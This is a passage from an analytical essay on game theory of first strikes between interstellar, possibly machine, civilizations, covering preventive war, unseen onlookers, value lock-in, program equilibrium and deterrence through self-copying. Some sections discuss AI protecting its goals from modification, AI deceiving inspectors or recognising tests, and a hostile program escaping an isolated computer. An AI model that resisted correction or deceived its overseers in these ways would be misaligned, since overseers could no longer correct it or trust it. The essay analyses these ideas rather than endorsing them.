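*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* considers the reverse case, a civilization whose clocks run slowly because it travels at nearly the speed of light. In one example, less than an hour passes on board for each year in the rest of the galaxy. A century of progress elsewhere would then take about four days on board, and rivals would seem to appear almost without warning. The paper argues that this is a strong motive to hide or to destroy possible enemies early. A fast-thinking civilization, by contrast, has more time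 to think between pieces of news, though the news takes just as many years to arrive.

### When one move can end the game

In the repeated game, players cooperate because a traitor has to live with an angry partner. A traitor that destroys its partner doesn't.

Now suppose that defecting means launching a strike, which eliminates the other player with probability 0.9. A target that survives never cooperates again, so the striker earns 1 in each later round, as before. If the strike succeeds, the striker's payoff in each later round depends on what life without the neighbor is worth. If that payoff is 3, the same as from cooperating, the striker's average payoff in later rounds is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. With 2.8 in place of P, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.91. If the payoff is 4, perhaps because the striker takes over its victim's resources, the average is 3.7. This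 is more than the 3 from cooperating, so cooperation can't be sustained however patient the players are.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, describe this incentive for war. Two rivals have good reasons to settle in the short run. But if doing better than the other today means doing better tomorrow as well, the rewards of victory compound, and a side that settles gives up its chance of a permanent advantage. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, find a similar effect. In their model of conflict over time, more is wasted when the players give more weight to the future, when resources can grow faster, when the players start with more resources and when conflict is more effective. A machine civilization might meet all four conditions.

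A long peace can also be expensive if each side has to stay armed. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its enemy forever costs more than trying to eliminate it. He quotes a 1953 letter in which US President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower thought the government might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment.

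Suppose two equal rivals each receive 0.5 units of resources per round and spend 0.1 guarding against each other. Peace leaves each with 0.4 per round. A war destroys 40 percent of one round's resources, and each side has an even chance of winning and keeping everything from then on, with no further need for guards. War is worth an average of 0.3 to each side in the first round and 0.5 in every later one, so it is the better choice if the discount factor per round is above 0.5. If a round lasts 100 years, a civilization that discounts the future at 1 percent a year keeps the peace, and one that discounts it at 0.001 percent goes to war. A longer time horizon favours war here, the opposite of its effect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

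The result depends on the winner having no other enemies. If it has to guard what it has won against third civilizations, and guarding twice as much takes twice the resources, a later round is worth only 0.4 on average. War then brings no long-run gain to offset its initial loss, so even a perfectly patient civilization stays at peace.

### Preventive war

The rivals in that example stay equally strong, but a neighbor that is getting stronger creates a different problem. Powell argues that if fighting destroys something of value, there is always some way to divide what is at stake that both sides would prefer to war. But they may be unable to commit to it. A rising state can promise its rival generous terms for the future, but once it is strong enough, it will do better by breaking the promise. The rival can foresee this and may attack while it still has the advantage. Such a *preventive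 war* can happen even when both sides understand each other perfectly.

Suppose a rising neighbor has a 20 percent chance of winning a war today and a 60 percent chance from the next round on, and that a war destroys a tenth of everything at stake. If the declining side attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the total per round. If it keeps the peace, it can at best have everything this round. After that, the neighbor will demand what it could expect from fighting, 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and leave 0.46. With a discount factor of 0.37, the first round gets 63 percent of the weight, so peace is worth 0.80 and the declining side accepts it. With a discount factor of 0.999, peace is worth only 0.46 and the declining side attacks. It prefers to attack once the discount factor exceeds about 0.52.

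In this model, patience leads to war only if the shift in power is large compared with what a war would destroy. If a war would destroy a tenth, even a perfectly patient state attacks only if its neighbor's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 11 percentage points. If a war would destroy half, no rise is large enough for it to attack.

Powell explains the danger of first-strike advantages similarly. A side that bargains instead of attacking gives the other side a chance to attack first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. If war destroys a tenth of what is at stake and both sides are patient, bargaining breaks down when attacking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 11 percentage points. A weapon that arrives without warning and succeeds nine times out of ten would give a far larger advantage.

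Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, allows a shift in power to continue over any number of periods and finds that war can occur under a broader set of conditions. Even a relatively slow shift can cause war if it persists, sometimes only after a delay. A civilization with a long horizon might therefore see a threat in a neighbor that gains a little power every millennium, while one with a short horizon would ignore it.

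It's unclear how far these models apply between stars. Powell's states fight over something they could divide, such as territory, and the declining state fears losing most of its share. Civilizations with their own stars may have little to divide. But the commitment problem remains, because a young civilization can't commit to not attacking once it is stronger.

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro describes work with Alexandre Debs that narrows the argument further. Large, rapid shifts in power rarely result from economic growth alone, and most come from military investment. A state won't make such an investment if rivals can see it, because it expects them to attack. Preventive war over these investments therefore requires uncertainty about what the other side is doing. Such uncertainty would be common between stars, because a rival could finish a weapon before news of the project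 arrived.

### How risk accumulates

Even a neighbor that isn't getting stronger becomes more dangerous over a longer horizon, because it has more chances to attack. In the strike condition, this raises p, the chance of being attacked if one doesn't strike first. Suppose a neighbor has a constant 0.1 percent chance of attacking in each millennium. The chance of at least one attack in n millennia is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1 percent over 10,000 years and 63 percent over a million. It passes 14.5 percent, the threshold in the starting case, at about 157,000 years. A civilization that looks 10,000 years ahead would therefore leave this neighbor alone, while one that looks a million years ahead would strike, even though they agree on the risk per millennium.

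The calculation overstates the case for striking because it treats an attack 150,000 years from now as no better than one today. A civilization that refrains and is attacked then would still have had those 150,000 years, whereas most of the risk from striking comes soon after the strike. If every year of survival is equally valuable, the civilization should compare its expected years of survival under each policy. Over a horizon of H years, striking gives an 85.5 percent chance of surviving the whole period, or 0.855H expected years. Refraining gives (1 − e^(−hH))/h expected years, where h is the risk of attack per year, here one in a million. Striking gives more only when H is above about 322,000 years, roughly twice the earlier figure.

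Discounting makes distant attacks matter even less. At a discount rate of r per year, an annual attack risk of h reduces the value of a civilization's future by a fraction h/(h + r). This reduction is 9 percent at a discount rate of 0.001 percent a year, which is too little to justify a strike, and 17 percent at 0.0005 percent, which is enough. A civilization can therefore be patient enough to cooperate with a partner tens of thousands of light-years away but not patient enough to attack this neighbor.

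So far, the neighbor is the only danger considered, but a civilization may also face attack from others it hasn't located. Striking the neighbor wouldn't remove those risks, so even a civilization that doesn't discount the future should strike only if the neighbor accounts for more than 14.5 percent of the total risk. Suppose the neighbor poses a risk of one in a million per year, which is 10 percent of the total, and undiscovered civilizations account for the rest. Refraining then gives an expected 100,000 years of survival, and striking gives 95,000. A longer horizon can't change this result, because it also gives the other civilizations more time to attack.

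A patient civilization can also watch and wait, as Lane suggests, if it stays well ahead of its neighbor. Waiting 10,000 years adds a 1 percent risk that the neighbor attacks first, which is worth accepting if the civilization can use the time to make its strike 91 percent reliable instead of 90. The constant rate of attack is only an assumption. If the neighbor's intentions were fixed, a long peace would be good evidence that it didn't intend to attack.

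### Onlookers that nobody has found

Undiscovered civilizations matter even more if they might respond to a strike. Powell's and Krainin's models include only two states, which know about each other. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, the computer scientist Harvey Dam asks how reliable the conclusions of such models are for a civilization that can't be sure it has found everyone nearby, a situation he calls an *open roster*. He examined sixteen treatments, which aren't a representative sample, and ten of them, including Powell's and Krainin's, assume a known set of players. The other six include unobserved players only in games without delays, in simulations or in informal arguments, such as Janne Korhonen's in 2013 about interstellar deterrence.

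The decision-maker in Dam's model is a *survival-seeker*, which wants to remain able to make decisions for as long as possible. It has located a neighbor and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Time then passes in steps. Civilizations that the survival-seeker hasn't observed may attack it, help it or strike the neighbor, and the model counts any of these as acting.

The main theorem starts with the choice that would be best if no unobserved civilization acted, and gives a threshold for the probability that one does act. If the survival-seeker's estimate of that probability is at or below the threshold, the same choice still gives it the longest expected survival, whatever else it believes about the unobserved civilizations. If its estimate is higher, the best choice depends on what it thinks they would do.

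One of the examples is about as favorable to striking as it could be. The neighbor is a known aggressor that will attack in every later step, and each attack has a 99 percent chance of being fatal. A strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying the aggressor. Attacks aside, the survival-seeker has a 90 percent chance of surviving each step. Over three steps, it can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking gains it 0.72 steps.

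Now consider the worst case for striking. An unobserved civilization destroys the aggressor in the first step anyway. After that, others help the survival-seeker if it did nothing and attack it if it struck. Doing nothing then gives up to 0.9 steps more than striking. If this case has probability w, and otherwise nobody else acts, striking is better on average as long as

(1 − w) × 0.72 > w × 0.9.

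This holds if w is below 0.445. No other behavior by the unobserved civilizations is worse for striking, so 0.445 is the threshold.

The threshold falls as the horizon lengthens. In general, it is m/(m + a(n − 1)), where m is the gain from striking if nobody else acts, a is the chance of getting through a quiet step and n is the number of later steps. The term a(n − 1) is the most that doing nothing could gain if others act. The table gives Dam's thresholds, along with m and a(n − 1) calculated from the rules of the model.

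| Later steps | Gain from striking if nobody else acts | Most that doing nothing could gain if others act | Threshold | Threshold if nobody would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold falls as the horizon grows mainly because the survival-seeker might get help. If nobody would help, the threshold hardly moves. The survival-seeker has a 10 percent chance of dying in every step even if nobody attacks it, so it can't expect to last much more than ten steps. Destroying the aggressor doesn't change that, so the gain from striking levels off. But a helper might make the survival-seeker almost certain to get through each step, and the value of this keeps growing with the horizon.

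The threshold also depends on how strong the help is. If help could raise the chance of getting through a quiet step only from 90 to 95 percent, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.30 over two hundred steps, instead of 0.039.

A sturdier civilization would also have less to gain from help. If its chance of surviving a quiet step is 99.9 percent and everything else stays the same, the threshold is about 0.45 over 200 steps and falls to about 0.04 only at 20,000 steps. Patience weakens the case for striking only if the horizon is long compared with how long the civilization would last anyway. For a machine civilization that was both patient and hard to kill, the case for striking might therefore change little.

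Distance has the opposite effect on the threshold. A distant onlooker takes longer to learn of the strike and respond, so its response has less time to help or harm the survival-seeker. Over six later steps, the threshold rises as the earliest possible response comes later.

| Earliest later step in which a response can arrive | Threshold over six later steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 0.453 |
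| 3 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.623 |
| 5 | 0.768 |

A civilization can't rely on these higher figures, because it can never be certain that it has found everyone nearby. The delay also makes little difference to a civilization that plans far ahead. Over two hundred later steps, the threshold is 0.040 if no response can arrive before the fifth step and 0.039 if one can arrive in the first.

Above the threshold of 0.039, some beliefs about the onlookers favor striking and others favor restraint. A civilization that thought they would probably ignore a strike might still do best to attack, so the threshold is not advice against striking whenever the chance of an onlooker acting is above 3.9 percent. Dam writes that the results "recommend no course", and the case for doing nothing has the same weakness. Its threshold is also always below one half, as long as a civilization near enough to respond at once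 can't be ruled out. The only exception is a civilization that knows every other option would destroy it.

Collaboration does better over long horizons if nobody else would help. Suppose the neighbor returns any collaboration and otherwise does nothing, and that collaborating makes the survival-seeker certain to get through each quiet step. The threshold for choosing collaboration over doing neither is then 0.10 over two later steps, 0.59 over twenty and 0.85 over sixty. If unobserved civilizations might help, the threshold over sixty steps is only 0.459, because the survival-seeker might get the same benefit without its neighbor.

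Onlookers can even make striking safer, through what Dam calls displacement. In one contrived example, a strong attacker has found the survival-seeker and has a single attack to use. If the survival-seeker does nothing, attacking it is worth 0.891 to the strong attacker, compared with 0.847 for attacking another target, so it attacks the survival-seeker. If the survival-seeker strikes its neighbor, the strike reveals it to a second, weak attacker, which attacks first with a 10 percent chance of success. Because the survival-seeker may then already be dead, the value of attacking it falls to 0.803, and the strong attacker chooses the other target. Striking raises the time the survival-seeker can expect to be present from 1.97 to 4.87 of seven steps, even though its neighbor was harmless.

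A civilization therefore needs evidence about how unobserved civilizations behave. *First Attack, Final Offensive* recounts Karim Jebari and Andrea Asker's 2024 argument that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many others exist and that something keeps them from attacking. If so, an old civilization might have better evidence of their restraint than a young one. It would be reassured if it had broadcast for a million years without being attacked. Hiding for that long would reveal much less about how others treat the civilizations they find.

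## Would stable values make machine civilizations easier to trust?

A long peace with a neighbor is reassuring only if the neighbor's goals will stay the same. Human societies change their goals within centuries, so a record of good behavior is weak evidence of how they will act in the distant future. A machine civilization might keep the same goals for millions of years. That would make it more predictable, which would help its neighbors if its goals were peaceful but put them in serious danger if they weren't.

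### Why a machine might keep its goals

An agent that wants to make paperclips can expect fewer of them if it starts wanting something else, so it has a reason to prevent that change. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems will try to express their goals as precise utility functions, and that almost all of these systems will then protect those functions from modification. The argument covers only final goals, since any sensible agent revises its plans when it learns something new. It may apply especially strongly to minds that can copy themselves, because such a mind might not care much whether a particular machine survives as long as another pursues the same goals.

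Human rulers have often wanted their values to outlive them, but they die and can't determine what the next generation will believe. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would remove this obstacle. They argue that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly, and to build institutions that would probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

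Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a government might keep its values stable. The government writes a constitution, trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and gives that AGI control of the police and the army. It also stores copies of the AGI in several places. The AGI's goal might gradually change as it learns, so the government occasionally reloads an original copy to check the current one. The essay compares this to being able to ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

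Stored copies decay, but a machine can repair them by comparing them with one another. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and once a year the machine resets every bit to the value that most copies have. With three copies, the repair fails if the same bit flips in two of them in the same year, so a mind of 10¹⁵ bits would collect about three trillion wrong bits in a billion years. With nine copies, the same bit would have to flip in five of them in the same year, and the chance of even one wrong bit in a billion years would be about 1 in 8,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, because comparing them can't reveal a design flaw that all nine share.

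The world around a machine civilization might also become less disruptive. Forethought points out that new technology has driven much of the upheaval in human history, and that such upheaval would stop at *technological maturity*, the hypothetical point at which a civilization has discovered essentially everything it could. If so, two mature civilizations would have less to fear from a technological explosion, because neither could suddenly overtake the other with a new invention. The dark-forest argument relies on that fear, so it would apply less well to two mature civilizations than to a mature one and a young one.

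These arguments concern what is possible, and even people who rely on them have doubts. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists the prospect of societies staying stable for billions of years among the weakest points in the blog's case for the importance of this century, and calls the blog's main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Present-day AI gives only a little evidence. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model's characteristics may become hard to change. The signs would include stable answers when someone rewords an instruction, internal features that survive further training, and refusals that only large changes to the model can reverse. The paper suggests that AGI-level reliability and capability probably require this consolidation. Even if that's right, surviving some extra training is a much weaker test of a preference than surviving a million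 years of redesign by the AI that holds it.

### How goals could still change

A machine civilization that can rewrite itself could lock in its goals, but it could also change them. It might change them to become a better partner. If others won't deal with a civilization that breaks its promises whenever it would benefit, it could gain by making promise-keeping one of its final goals and letting others verify that it had done so. It might also deter blackmail by making itself so averse to giving in that nobody would bother to try.

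The meaning of a goal can also change while its wording stays the same. Suppose a civilization's founders told it never to harm living things. A million years later it meets a society of uploaded minds and has to decide whether they are alive. Reloading an original copy doesn't settle this, because the original has never considered the question either. A goal stated in terms of "neighbors", "harm" or "attack" could leave a great deal undecided when civilizations from different stars meet.

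A civilization with many minds may also contain factions. Even if each faction keeps its own goals, the balance of power between them may shift, and to an outsider the civilization as a whole would seem to have changed. Forethought imagines an extreme solution, a Soviet Union in which every member of the Politburo, the police and the army is a copy of Stalin. But identical copies can still quarrel if each wants power for itself, and copies in distant colonies would have different experiences. Over cosmic time, a disaster might also destroy the faction that had kept the peace.

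The builders of an AI may not want it to have fixed goals. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model how a human population's norms evolve when its members use AI often. They warn of value lock-in when the AI's alignment doesn't adapt as the norms change. Developers who accept this warning would build AI whose values follow those of its society. If that AI eventually replaced the society, its values would have no fixed point of reference, and nobody could predict how they would change.

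None of this makes value stability unlikely. A civilization with mature technology that badly wanted stable values might well achieve them. But an outsider can't infer that a neighbor's goals are fixed just because it is a machine, and would have to consider both possibilities.

### Fixed and drifting intentions

Call a neighbor hostile if it will attack sooner or later whatever anyone else does. Suppose that a hostile neighbor has a 1 percent chance of attacking in each millennium, and let q be the chance that this particular neighbor is hostile. If intentions never change, the chance of an attack within n millennia is

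p = q(1 − 0.99ⁿ).

As n grows, p approaches q but never exceeds it, because waiting longer doesn't make a peaceful neighbor attack. If q is 0.05, p stays below 0.05. Striking in the starting case still leaves a 14.5 percent chance of being attacked, so it makes the civilization less safe, however long the time horizon.

Suppose that a peaceful neighbor has a 0.1 percent chance of turning hostile in each millennium. The probability that it is hostile, p, then keeps growing toward certainty. Starting from the same 5 percent, p passes 14.5 percent after about 200,000 years and reaches 61 percent after a million. Slight drift can therefore reverse the decision for a civilization that looks far enough ahead.

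Fixed intentions also make a peaceful past more informative. Suppose the neighbor initially has a 30 percent chance of being hostile. A peaceful neighbor is certain to stay quiet for 200 millennia, while a hostile one does so with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.134. After 200 quiet millennia, the chance that the neighbor is hostile is

(0.3 × 0.134) / (0.3 × 0.134 + 0.7) = 0.054.

A neighbor whose danger was twice the threshold is now well below it. The table compares fixed and drifting intentions, using the same illustrative rates.

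| Initial chance that the neighbor is hostile | Intentions | Chance of attack within 100,000 years | Chance of attack within a million years | Chance that it is hostile after 200,000 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Fixed | 3% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 5% | Drifting | 7% | 61% | 9% |
| 30% | Fixed | 19% | 30% | 5% |
| 30% | Drifting | 21% | 71% | 14% |

With drift, the chance that a neighbor is hostile settles at 10 percent however long the peace lasts, because at that level peaceful neighbors turn hostile just fast enough to offset the reassurance from further quiet. Since a hostile neighbor attacks at a rate of 1 percent per millennium, the overall risk of attack is 0.1 percent per millennium. This is the steadily accumulating risk discussed in connection with long time horizons.

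Waiting for this evidence can be dangerous. If intentions are fixed and a civilization starts with a 30 percent estimate that its neighbor is hostile, it needs about 92,000 quiet years to bring that estimate below 14.5 percent, and it has an 18 percent chance of being attacked during that time. Under the strike condition, a civilization that looked more than about 66,000 years ahead would strike at the start instead of waiting. If it counted years of survival, that figure would be about 150,000. A long peace is therefore most useful to a civilization that has already lived through it, perhaps because it had no weapons at first or hadn't noticed its neighbor.

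The ceiling on p also assumes that a peaceful neighbor won't attack out of fear. Stable values don't guarantee this, because fear depends on beliefs. If both sides start with an estimate of 30 percent, each may strike to protect itself even though both have always wanted peace and would have continued to want it.

### What a quiet neighbor may be waiting for

A hostile neighbor may stay quiet because it is still too weak to win. Shulman observes that an AI with a lower chance of winning a conflict has less reason to start one rather than cooperate. This makes a weak neighbor less dangerous for now, but it also means that its good behavior reveals little about its goals. Suppose that half of all hostile neighbors would wait at least 200,000 years to build up their strength. After 200,000 quiet years, an initial estimate of 30 percent that a neighbor is hostile would fall only to about 20 percent,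 which is still above the threshold.

Fixed goals can be misleading, because the same goal can lead to peace in one century and war in another. A civilization that wants as much energy as possible may trade with its neighbor while war would use too much energy, then attack once it has a weapon that takes little energy to build and use, even though its values haven't changed. The neighbor needs to know whether those values rule out an attack even when it would succeed. A peaceful record is good evidence that they do only if the civilization could have attacked safely at some point and didn't.

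A civilization with a fixed hostile goal also can't be persuaded to give it up. If values can drift, a dangerous neighbor may become friendly, as has happened many times between human states. A civilization that is sure its neighbor's hostility is permanent has less reason to be patient. It could still offer a bargain or threaten to retaliate, since a hostile civilization usually wants to survive too, but any peace would depend on keeping those incentives in place.

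### Programs that read each other

Machines might have a faster way to learn each other's goals than watching for 200,000 years, because a machine's goals depend on its code, and in principle another machine can read that code.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how this could change a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program to a shared computer, which runs both programs and lets each read the other's text before choosing a move. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate, and each player earns 3 under the payoffs used for the repeated game. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that several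 earlier authors, beginning with McAfee in 1984, described the same program.

This kind of cooperation matters for first strikes because it doesn't rely on punishment in future rounds, which a successful strike would prevent. Players respond to a betrayal in the same move, so even those who expect never to meet again can cooperate.

However, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) confirms that mutual defection is still an equilibrium when programs can read each other. If the other player submits a program that always defects, the best reply is to defect too.

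Tennenholtz's program is also fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a single irrelevant comment to one copy makes the other defect against it. Two civilizations with separate origins wouldn't have identical code unless they first agreed to adopt the same text. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) looks for an alternative that doesn't need exact copies.

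One alternative uses proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) constructs programs that can cooperate with programs written differently and never cooperate with one that defects. In the simplest version, a program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. When two such programs meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, but they can still prove that both will cooperate, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The programs can prove this if-then claim by reading each other's code, so by Löb's theorem they can prove that both cooperate, and they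 do.

Another approach is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that do this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* and regard them as relatively robust, because they respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike. If two programs simulate each other, the process might never end. One solution is for each program to cooperate without running a simulation in a small share of cases, so that every chain of simulations eventually stops.

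All these results assume that players are willing to show their code, but a civilization's code might reveal where it keeps its weapons or how to disable them. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends program equilibrium to players who have private information and can use programs that disclose it only under certain conditions. For example, a civilization might reveal its defenses only to a neighbor whose program would reveal that neighbor's defenses in return and wouldn't exploit what it learned.

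### From a shared computer to separate stars

Tennenholtz's players can't lie about their programs, because the shared computer runs whatever they submit. Civilizations around different stars have no such computer, so one of them can transmit the code of a peaceful mind while a different mind controls its weapons. The receiver might verify everything about the code except whether it is in use. A hostile civilization would send the same peaceful program as a friendly one, just as it would send the same friendly message, so the chain of suspicion returns.

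Light delay causes a second problem. Code from a star 50 light-years away is at least 50 years old when it arrives. If the sender's goals have a 0.1 percent chance of drifting each millennium, the delay hardly matters, because the chance that they drifted in those 50 years is about 1 in 20,000. But a civilization can also replace a program within hours. With drift this slow, an old transmission would be almost as reliable as a new one if the receiver knew that the sender had sent its real code and had not replaced it since.

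The receiver also has to examine a program that a stranger wrote. Simulation requires running it, and Naudé suggests that a hostile AI might send such a program to destroy young civilizations. An isolated computer would reduce the danger, but the program might exploit a flaw in the isolation or persuade its examiners to release it. It is safer to try to prove how the program will behave without running it, but no general method can do this for every program, and one the size of a civilization's mind may be too complicated for any proof the receiver could find.

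Physical inspection could help. Forethought argues that two countries could bind themselves indefinitely with a treaty enforced by AGI, if they could verify that all the military and police AIs on both sides were aligned with it. This would require much better *interpretability*, the ability to understand what a neural network is doing from its internal workings. Inspectors on Earth could visit the machines, but an AI inspector sent to another star would travel for decades or centuries, giving the host plenty of time to prepare. The host might hide a second army, show the inspector a false one, or alter the inspector so that it sent home a favorable report. The host might also suspect that the inspector was a spy or a weapon.

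But an inspection can be useful without proving anything. Suppose a civilization gives a 30 percent chance that its neighbor is hostile. If a hostile neighbor would fool the inspector one time in five, a clean report lowers the estimate to about 8 percent, which is below the threshold of 14.5 percent. If it would fool the inspector half the time, the estimate falls only to about 18 percent. The inspector has to detect a hostile neighbor slightly more than 60 percent of the time for a clean report to change the decision. That is much easier than achieving certainty, although it's hard to say how anyone would estimate an alien civilization's skill at deception.

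Civilizations might also exchange copies of their minds. Each host could question the copy it received and place it in thousands of simulated crises to see when it attacked. The host still could not be sure that the copy matched the mind in charge at home, or that it hadn't behaved well because it recognized the tests. Holding the copy hostage would also give the host little leverage, since the copy's makers would have others.

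The most promising arrangement might be to recreate the shared computer by having two civilizations build an AI together, inspect every part, and give it control over weapons in both systems. This would protect each civilization from the weapons the AI controls, but no inspector can be sure that a rival has declared every weapon it has. The arrangement also requires a good deal of contact and trust beforehand, so it would be more useful for preserving an existing peace than for helping strangers establish one.

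### Promises and threats

A civilization that could bind itself to keep a promise could also bind itself to carry out a threat. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that advanced AI could allow a country to commit irrevocably to retaliate if attacked with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt the country itself.

A binding threat to retaliate can deter a strike. In the starting case, a target that survives a strike always hits back. If survivors never did, an attacker would face only the 5 percent chance of an onlooker's response, and the threshold for striking would fall from 14.5 percent to 5 percent. A civilization that binds itself to retaliate restores the higher threshold, provided its neighbors know about the commitment and believe it.

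The same power allows extortion. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that minimum is 1. Suppose both players submit the same program. If the two texts match, the program makes the first player cooperate 40 percent of the time and the second always cooperate. If they don't match, it defects. The first player earns 4.2 on average and the second 1.2. If either submits a different program, the other's program defects and the one who switched earns at most 1, so this too is an equilibrium. An extortionist could commit to this program first, leaving its victim to choose between 1.2 and at most 1.

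Commitments between two parties can also harm a third. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match their competitors' prices. A shop that cuts its price wins no customers, because its competitors match the cut, so all the shops can keep charging their customers what a monopolist would. Similarly, two machine civilizations that trusted each other completely could agree to divide up a weaker neighbor's resources.

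Light delay makes threats particularly dangerous. Suppose two civilizations 50 light-years apart each see an advantage in being the first to announce an irrevocable demand, such as "disarm or we will attack". Each commits itself before it can know that the other has done the same. Fifty years later, both learn that they are bound to fight a war neither wanted. They might have backed down if their commitments had been revocable.

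## Does self-copying protect against a first strike?

A first strike can backfire if anyone on the other side survives and can hit back. A civilization made of software would be harder to attack safely because it could keep copies of itself in many places, and an attacker would have to destroy every copy that had weapons or could build them. Having copies may not make the civilization more peaceful, because it has less to fear from starting a war if it expects to survive retaliation.

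### How copies could spread

Moving a biological population between stars would be very hard. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev 2026) lists what a colony would have to carry, including life support, medical systems, heavy shielding and a society able to reproduce itself. A machine "seed" could be much smaller and travel more slowly. It could lie dormant for ages, and its makers could launch so many that losing most wouldn't matter. Once one seed had built a receiver and a computer, its makers could send more minds there as a signal, at the speed of light.

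Ivliev counts about 10,000 possible targets within 100 light-years. A civilization launching one probe a year could send one to each target in 10,000 years, and at 1 percent of the speed of light the farthest would need another 10,000 years to arrive. If each successful probe then built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years. These are order-of-magnitude estimates for machines that nobody has built, but even a thousand sites would be enough to affect an attacker's decision to strike.

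### What an attacker has to destroy

Suppose, for illustration, that a strike destroys each site with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and that any surviving site retaliates. The chance s that the strike leaves no site able to retaliate is then 0.99 raised to the power of the number of sites. If there is also a 5 percent chance that an onlooker responds, the striker's chance f of being attacked anyway rises quickly as the number of sites grows. The last column gives the results when the attacker sends two weapons to each site and they fail independently, so that each site has a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving.

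| Sites | s with one weapon per site | f with one weapon per site | f with two weapons per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | nearly 1 | 0.14 |

If an attacker sends one weapon to each site, a target needs only 64 sites to make retaliation or an onlooker's attack more likely than not. Sending a second weapon to each site removes nearly all of this protection. An attacker that sends 2,000 weapons against 1,000 sites faces about the same risk as one that sends ten weapons against ten sites.

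The second weapon helps the attacker only if sites survive because weapons fail. If each site instead has a 1 percent chance of being unknown to the attacker, the chance that at least one of a thousand sites survives stays near 1, however many weapons the attacker sends to the known sites. The protection therefore comes mostly from sites that the attacker can't find or whose position it can't predict.

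The copies become harder to find as an attacker's information ages. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens*, calculates that even if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbors would be about 200 light-years apart on average. An attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived. At Ivliev's rate of one probe a year, the target could have launched 400 more in that time, though most would still be in flight.

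Deterrence also depends on the number of sites that can retaliate, which may be much smaller than the number of copies. A thousand archives can preserve a civilization without threatening anyone. If only ten sites have weapons or the factories to make them, f is 0.14 with one weapon per site, however many archives survive. A backup that includes a small factory deters far better than one that only stores minds, because it can rebuild.

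### The chance of punishment

Korhonen's paper applies nuclear deterrence theory to interstellar attack. Its title refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. Korhonen argues that a civilization would be unwise to attack another merely because the other might become a threat. To escape punishment, the attacker has to identify the right targets, hit them with enough force, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid any third civilization able and willing to attack it.

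Korhonen multiplies the probabilities of these four successes. If each is 0.95, the product is 0.815, which leaves an 18.5 percent chance of punishment. If each is 0.90, that chance rises to 34 percent. The calculation uses the same formula for f as before, with s split into three parts. *First Attack, Final Offensive* notes that 0.95 is an assumed value.

Multiplying the four probabilities assumes that they are independent, or that each is the probability of success given the earlier successes. If neither is true, the chance of punishment could be anywhere from 5 percent, if the four kinds of failure always coincide, to 20 percent, if they never do. Korhonen's 18.5 percent is therefore close to the worst case for the attacker. The failures might well coincide, because an attacker with poor intelligence is likely both to miss targets and to overlook the victim's allies. If each probability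 were 0.90, the range would be 10 to 40 percent.

The figure of 0.95 is itself a high estimate of the attacker's chances if the target has spread out. To be 95 percent sure of having found all of a thousand sites, an attacker has to be about 99.995 percent sure of having found each one, assuming the chances of missing each site are independent. Reaching that level of certainty seems a more serious problem for the attacker than anything in the multiplication.

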